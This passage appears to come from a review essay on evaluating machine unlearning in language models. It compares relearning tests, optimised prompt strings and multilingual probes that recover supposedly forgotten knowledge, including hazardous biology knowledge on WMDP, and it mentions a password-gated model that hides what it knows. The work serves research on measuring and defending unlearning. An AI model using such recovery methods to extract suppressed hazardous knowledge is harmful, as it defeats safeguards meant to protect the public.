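$$1 - \exp\!\left(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r\right),$$

where σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance along that direction, *T<sub>r</sub>* the number of relearning steps and *c* a constant. Changes along the dominant directions are therefore quick to reverse, so Xiao and colleagues push the unlearning into the minor ones.

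However, low recovery is weaker evidence than high recovery, because a method might make the model hard to fine-tune without removing any knowledge. The example in the comments under his post is a model that answers only when the prompt contains a password. The model would still have the knowledge, but the test could miss it.

### Whether the test supplies the answers

Three of TOFU's five authors, Zhili Feng, Avi Schwarzschild and Zico Kolter, also co-wrote a critique of relearning tests, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that such tests can put information into a model and then count it as information the model had kept. An evaluator could then reject an unlearning method that had worked.

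Feng and colleagues' main experiment involves no unlearning. It uses Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed and so can't know anything about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on questions about other authors. Accuracy rose significantly. The model had no hidden knowledge to recover, so it must have learned something from the training questions that helped it answer the others. TOFU's machine-written biographies probably share patterns that help a model recognise the right option.

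If the same thing happens in a relearning test, a rise in accuracy on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge was only hidden. Removing every direct answer from the new text doesn't solve the problem, because a pattern in the text can help a model choose among options without stating any answer.

Prompts can carry information too. Some attacks place an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits of answers needed for 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The calculation doesn't show that the string contains those answers, and the attack they discuss optimised the string on fewer than ten questions. In a follow-up, they optimised a string on a model that had overfitted to the test questions, and it raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.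 The gain could come from leaked knowledge, or from the string helping a small model to use knowledge it already had.

They also found that the results depend on format. Relearning usually needed fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning, so an evaluator who happens to know the format will find more. The scoring of multiple-choice questions matters as well. One can take the letter that the model considers most likely, or the answer whose full text it considers most likely:

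$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell\mid p), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{\log P(a\mid q)}{|a|}$$

Here *p* is the question with its four options, *q* is the question alone, and |*a*| is the answer's length. After relearning, the models tended to regain their original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when scored by the answer's letter but not when scored by its text, and the gap was widest for NPO. With an optimised string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

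Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. "Minimal information injection" means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they ask researchers to state a budget for what an attack may add. "Downstream task awareness" means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing, and researchers should report leakage in each format. They also recommend tests for memorised text, but warn that these are one-sided, because a short prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage shows that the passage is still there, while failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that it is gone.

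The strength of the case for suppression depends on the kind of answer the model has to give. Hu and Feng both gave a plain Phi-1.5 information about TOFU authors, and only Feng saw an improvement. Feng's model chose among four options, where a vague pattern is enough, while Hu's had to produce exact titles. The objection is therefore strong against multiple-choice scores but weak against titles or sentences from a novel. Hu's control isn't perfect, since a plain Phi-1.5 hasn't learned about TOFU's other 190 authors either, but knowing about them would probably not help it guess a particular title.

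The case is less clear for WMDP, but the results of Xiao and colleagues offer a rough check. Retraining on the same facts in *T* raised accuracy by 26 points after RMU and by 6 points after their best method. If those facts had taught the answers in *V*, they should have taught them to both models. Teaching therefore probably explains only a small part of the recovery after RMU, unless the second model had become a poor learner in general. A model that picks the right letter half the time still knows something, even if it can't write out the answer. But its multiple-choice score is weak evidence of what an attacker could get it to write.

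### Shared wording and shared topic

The new text in Hu's experiments was mostly about the same subject as the forgotten material. BLUR, which uses graded sets of relearning data, seemed to confirm that models recover more when the new text is closer in topic to what they forgot. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that much of the effect comes from sentence structure.

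They unlearned ten TOFU authors from a Llama 2 model, then tried to recover the authors' full names by training it on new data. One set of data asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in questions phrased like the test questions. Similarity to the test questions, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. Training on the second set recovered more names whether the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered no names, while the second recovered them within a few updates.

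The result is surprising because only the first set contains the missing names. It is evidence against the idea that the model learns the names from the new data, and it supports the view that they were suppressed rather than erased. It also weakens the explanation based on topic.

To see why, Yoon and colleagues separated the stock phrasing of each answer ("The full name of the author is") from the name itself and compared the model's average loss on the two:

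$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose during unlearning, so the methods suppressed the phrasing more than the name. Fine-tuning on sentences with the same phrasing restores that phrasing, and the name then returns too. This fits Hu's experiment with "Anthony" and "Mark", and may also explain why Feng found faster recovery when the formats matched.

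If that is right, the remedy is to vary the wording before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, the names no longer came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, and its average score on the retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

Their re-analysis of BLUR is less convincing than this experiment. They point out that BLUR's sets differ in size, so the model received more updates on some than on others. With equal numbers of steps, closely related text lost most of its advantage, and on the Harry Potter task even Lorem Ipsum did about as well. But they report the best score at any step, which favours chance peaks. BLUR's sets also hardly differ in sentence similarity (0.18 to 0.22 on WMDP), so it is doubtful that structure explains BLUR's ranking.

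### The retrained model as a control

Hu and Feng each used a control model that had never learned the target. The better control is a retrained model given the same further fine-tuning as the unlearned one. Anything the retrained model gains comes from the fine-tuning, so only what the unlearned model gains beyond that is evidence of hidden knowledge.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. In one experiment the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was around 50%, about the same as for the retrained model. They then fine-tuned both models on the retain set alone. With several unlearning methods, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, although it had not seen them again. The retrained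 model stayed at about 50%, so the fine-tuning alone can't explain the rise.

The comparison is uninformative for typical pictures because the retrained model classifies them correctly anyway. The models most resistant to relearning had weights further from the original model's, but they also tended to do worse on new images.

The experiment shows that relearning can expose real traces of deleted data, and that a score matching the retrained model's doesn't rule them out. Its implications for language models are less clear. Siddiqui and colleagues chose images because knowledge in text is hard to delimit. Many documents may support the same fact, a model may infer it from other facts, and the result may depend on the question's wording. An unusual picture is most like a memorised passage or an isolated private fact, and least like expertise in biology. Even that comparison is uncertain, since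 Deeb and Roger could not recover random birthdays, which are about as isolated as facts can be.

The same control would take little extra work on TOFU, because anyone who runs the benchmark already has a retrained model. If Hu and Feng are both right, further fine-tuning should raise the multiple-choice scores of both the retrained and the unlearned model, but only the unlearned model should begin to name the missing books.

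## Where the field agrees and where standards still differ

Much of Thaker's criticism is now widely accepted. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) concede that *OpenUnlearning*, their shared software framework for testing unlearning methods, rests on benchmarks that critics regard as "weak measures of unlearning progress", and that the split into forget and retain questions needs more scrutiny. Three of these researchers, Pratyush Maini, Zachary Lipton and Zico Kolter, helped to build TOFU. The other two TOFU authors co-wrote Feng and colleagues' criticism of relearning tests, so all five have now questioned how the field measures success.

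Recent surveys agree with Thaker's critiques. Lizzo and Heck write that forget and retain sets with little overlap create "overly optimistic impressions" of performance. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes relearning as a frequently used test of robustness. Shankar and colleagues complain that studies are hard to compare because they lack a common standard.

Practice has begun to change too. Dorna and colleagues replaced TOFU's test questions with paraphrases because the originals also appear in the training data. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) also uses paraphrases, judges answers by meaning as well as wording, and counts the worst result across the variants. Hardly anyone now defends one forget score and one retain score as enough, and most agree that a test should vary the wording and try to recover the forgotten knowledge.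 Researchers still disagree about what counts as unlearning and what evidence could establish it.

### Blocking answers or changing the weights

Thaker and colleagues accept filters when users have only API access, and add that these may work better than changing the weights. Dorna and colleagues are more interested in removing the data's influence from the weights. They call prompt-based methods "not practically scalable" as deletion requests accumulate, but give no measurements to support this.

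The objection is fair for some methods but weak for others. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that putting examples of what to forget into the prompt can take more computation than fine-tuning, because the model must process them again whenever the selection changes. But a filter that searches for names needs only one more line per request. Fine-tuning also has trouble with repeated requests because, as Barez and colleagues note, each new round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded.

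A better argument for changing the weights is that a filter leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker may recover it with unusual prompts or further fine-tuning. Lizzo and Heck therefore call guardrails "behavioral rather than representational". But in relearning experiments, researchers have also recovered knowledge from models whose weights had been changed, so the two approaches differ less in practice than one would expect from this argument.

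*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) criticizes current tests for favoring methods designed to block answers. Most tests count a model's failure to give the right answer as success, so these methods can score better without making the model any more like a retrained one. The paper accepts that suppression may be a worthwhile goal but argues that it should not be called unlearning.

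Thaker's position paper allows filters, but it also recommends reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of training data, and a filter removes none of that influence from the model. The two recommendations are consistent only if "influence" means influence on what users see. This dispute is largely about a word. Whether a filter is adequate depends on who can access the weights, which a company usually knows for its own product.

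### What a model is supposed to forget

Thaker and colleagues would define unlearning as removing the influence of specific points in the training data and call the rest "censorship" or "alignment". They argue that if a benchmark does not specify the data to remove, nobody can work out how the model should behave afterwards. For example, RMU's near-chance score on ordinary virology might be a side effect, or it might be the correct result of removing what the forget documents taught. RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, names only a person to forget and requires the model to keep what it knows about closely related subjects. The methods tested in the benchmark couldn't forget the person and keep the related knowledge at once, and it's unclear whether any method could.

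A model retrained without the hazardous papers is the wrong standard for WMDP, which targets dangerous knowledge regardless of which document the model learned it from. Such a model would satisfy Thaker's definition, but it would still be dangerous if it could work out the papers' contents from ordinary biology.

Barez and colleagues use "unlearning" for both data removal and capability control, but they treat the two separately and are pessimistic about the second. They consider privacy the "most viable application" because a request concerns identifiable data, whereas a model can rebuild a capability from harmless parts, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. Removing knowledge may also do harm, because security professionals need to know about software vulnerabilities and a model without that knowledge may fail to recognise them in new code. Barez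 and colleagues mainly argue these points rather than measure them. If they are right, a safety evaluation has to test what someone can accomplish with the model, including by deliberate attack, and not only which facts it has forgotten.

Even under a narrower definition, the forget set is hard to find. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, consider a request to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book. The requester can name the work but can't list the passages in the training data that taught it to the model. In one training corpus, at least 147 documents contain text matching the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". On the web, the lyrics appear in a Python file and a sandwich review. Matching text can also be older than the work. A recent song by The Weeknd overlaps with a corpus compiled before the song's release because it quotes a 1910 poem.

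Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs and 50 books. It slides a window along each work, gives the model 100 characters, and counts the next 100 as extractable if the model assigns them a probability of at least 0.001. Jha and colleagues selected 50 works for each of six models, built forget sets in several ways and ran the same unlearning method, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), on each. They then counted how many extractable passages had disappeared:

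| How they built the forget set | Loss in the 50 works to forget | Loss in works to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search, later training corpus | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact matches, later training corpus | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

Search removed little, and it removed at least as much from works that were not targeted as from those that were. Training on the test passages removed nearly everything from both groups. It also lowered scores on a reasoning test by 16 points on average, and by 38 for one Llama model. That is a more serious side effect than losing the ability to recite other songs, which perhaps few people would mind.

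The choice of unlearning method mattered as much as the forget set. On three of the models, with forget sets from the pretraining corpus, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the target passages. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to forget, removed 98.2% of them, but also 83.5% of the passages to keep. With the test passages as the forget set, UNDIAL left average general ability about the same, so the damage to reasoning was not inevitable. No combination of method and forget set was selective, though. TOFU and WMDP supply the forget data, so a ranking of methods on either benchmark may not hold when someone has to find the data first.

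Other researchers have started to work on the same problem. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares ways of building a forget set without access to the original data. It uses TOFU because the true forget set is available there for comparison. The paper's own method, which checks for hallucinated facts, interfered least with knowledge outside the target.

### Better tests or proofs

Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks specify the data to remove, include several question formats, and hold some formats back so that researchers can't fit their methods to them. Papers should also state a threat model that covers what kinds of questions users may ask and how often, whether they can download or fine-tune the weights, and whether the API returns probabilities or only text. The threat model should also say whether an attacker may have kept a copy of the old model, since comparing it with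 the new one could reveal the removed data.

But they doubt that any list of questions can be complete, and for privacy they ultimately want guarantees. One route is exact unlearning, with schemes like SISA. Another is differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any record can affect the trained model. If two data sets *D* and *D′* differ in *k* records, the basic form of the guarantee for a training procedure *M* is

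$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of outcomes *S*. Suppose that ε is 0.1. Removing one record can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. For 100 records the bound is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Protecting large groups of records requires a much smaller ε, usually at a high cost in performance. Thaker and colleagues therefore hope for a weaker definition made for unlearning, and suggest the mutual information between the removed data and the model, the quantity that Deeb and Roger use in their definition.

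These guarantees mostly exist for simple models or for data added in fine-tuning. In their survey, Lizzo and Heck find none that is practical for large language models. Applying the recommendation to the main training run of such a model still requires more research, so anyone choosing a method today needs tests.

Dorna and colleagues try to make the tests better by testing the metrics themselves. Their paper, which Dorna and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, comes with more than 450 models. They trained 60 of these from a Llama model with one billion parameters so that they would know the right answer in advance. Half had learned the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, some from paraphrases or biographies. The other half had not, although some had learned false answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities. The faithfulness of a metric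 is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random model from the first half than to a random model from the second:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \Pr\left[m(\text{knows}) > m(\text{does not know})\right]$$

Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

Robustness is about whether a metric's verdict survives changes to the model. Dorna and colleagues took roughly 400 unlearned models, excluded those that had lost over a fifth of their utility or that the metric did not consider unlearned, and trained the rest on the forget set for one pass. They gave retrained models the same training and compared the increases in the metric:

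$$R = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{retrained}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{retrained}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{before}}},\; 1\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models score 0.10 before this training, and that afterwards the retrained model scores 0.40 and the unlearned model 0.70. Then *R* is 0.30 divided by 0.60, or 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much from the same text, so it had probably kept something that the metric missed. If the unlearned model had reached 0.40 instead, *R* would be 1.

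Most relearning studies of language models lack this control. The new text contains the answers, so the comparison measures how fast knowledge returns but can't show whether harmless text would bring it back.

The other change is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and adds no knowledge. Here the robustness score is the metric's value before quantisation divided by its value after, again with a maximum of 1, so only a rise counts against the metric. (With the labels that the paper uses for relearning, its printed formula would be upside down, but its explanation makes sense only this way round.)

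Dorna and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in this approach. Every model in the comparison learned TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so the metrics are judged on a benchmark that the researchers themselves describe as limited. A metric that works there might fail on knowledge from the main training run. The comparison is still useful for identifying metrics that can't separate the two groups even under these conditions, since such metrics aren't worth much.

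The two camps disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Thaker's group also advises researchers to work on fine-tuning data "in the vein of TOFU", where retraining is possible. Benchmarks can reveal a method's failures even though they can't prove that any method works, and eight months after the position paper, the group published another one, *BLUR*, which revealed failures that asking forget and retain questions separately had missed.

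### Which measures to trust

Thaker and colleagues recommend membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. It suits their definition because it checks for traces of the data itself and doesn't depend on whether the model answers a question. Others had called such tests impractical because they require retraining. Thaker and colleagues reply that retraining is practical for fine-tuning data, and that newer statistical methods may make it unnecessary.

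Dorna and colleagues put four such tests through their comparison, along with eight other metrics. The one that came first was extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens and *k* is the smallest number of tokens that is enough. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. These are some of the results:

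| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

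The best membership tests detect whether a model has learned the data about as well as any other measure. But their combined robustness is only about 0.5, and Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. Quantisation causes most of the shortfall in robustness. Under relearning, the LOSS test does about as well as exact memorisation and better than the truth ratio.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which extends the comparison to 20 metrics, gives a reason to distrust the quantisation scores. Quantisation can make a model write worse, which lowers its word overlap with the right answer even if it retains the knowledge, and the formula gives a better score for that drop. Extraction strength also depends on exact wording, so it may benefit in the same way. Without quantisation, the same harmonic mean of the other two scores is highest for the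 probability of a paraphrased answer (0.82), followed by extraction strength (0.78), with LOSS and exact memorisation tied at 0.71. This still supports extraction strength fairly well, but makes the case against membership inference weaker than the published ranking suggests.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that process images as well as text. Its membership tests were less robust to relearning than to quantisation, the reverse of the LOSS result, but Min-K++ again came last overall.

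Dorna and colleagues' own ranking of unlearning methods provides the best argument for keeping membership inference. They score each method on forgetting, utility and privacy, where privacy means that four membership tests give similar results for the unlearned and the retrained model. SimNPO comes first with 0.53, and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, comes last with 0.009. Without the privacy score, GradDiff comes first with 0.87. Its forgetting score is 0.97, far above the 0.31 of the retrained model, which never saw the data to be forgotten. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a ranking that puts GradDiff first can't be right.

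### What to answer instead

Evaluators also disagree about what an unlearned model should do when someone asks about the forgotten subject. *ReLearn* (2025) calls for the model to behave as if it had never seen the data and still give a fluent, relevant answer. If asked how fans can contact someone named Priya Gupta, for example, the model should mention ordinary electronic channels and not produce her email address or gibberish. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) calls for the answer to reflect honestly what the model knows after unlearning. It proposes asking again after a refusal and treating the refusal as dishonest if the model then gives the answer.

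Matching a retrained model and refusing to answer both have drawbacks. TOFU's retrained model makes up details about authors who were not in its training data, and a false biography of a real person might be worse for that person than the true one. A refusal avoids this, but if the model refuses only for people who have requested deletion, it reveals who they are. Refusal seems clearly better for hazardous knowledge, where there is no such secret to protect. Thaker and colleagues leave the general question open. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of reference model. If the retrained model had also been trained to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information, an unlearned model could match it without making anything up.

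### Forgetting in one language

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue that privacy requires that nobody can recover the information by any of a stated set of routes, not just that the model appears to forget it on a particular test. They say tests can provide evidence of privacy but can't certify it.

They use language as their example. They translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with additional versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, and removed the largest forget set from a Llama 3 model in one language at a time. After unlearning in English, the model passed TOFU's forget test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed in Hindi script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not carry over consistently to the other languages. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because bilingual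 reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample in Hindi script and 94.25% of the romanised version.

The Hindi result is weaker evidence of a leak than Lizzo and Heck suggest. TOFU's test measures whether a model is distinguishable from a retrained one, and a model can fail it without revealing anything. In their comparison of methods, gradient ascent reduced the model's utility to zero and still failed the test, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−22</sup>. So the failure in Hindi shows that unlearning did not have the intended effect there, but not that a Hindi speaker could extract the facts. Lizzo and Heck also tested only their own method, and only on fictional facts.

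They propose that benchmarks test forgetting on the original questions, on paraphrases and translations, and under deliberate attack. They also propose that researchers who claim a model has forgotten something should state which ways of retrieving the information they tried. This is close to Thaker's request for a threat model, and it would let a reader see, for example, that a model had passed in English but had not been tested in Hindi.
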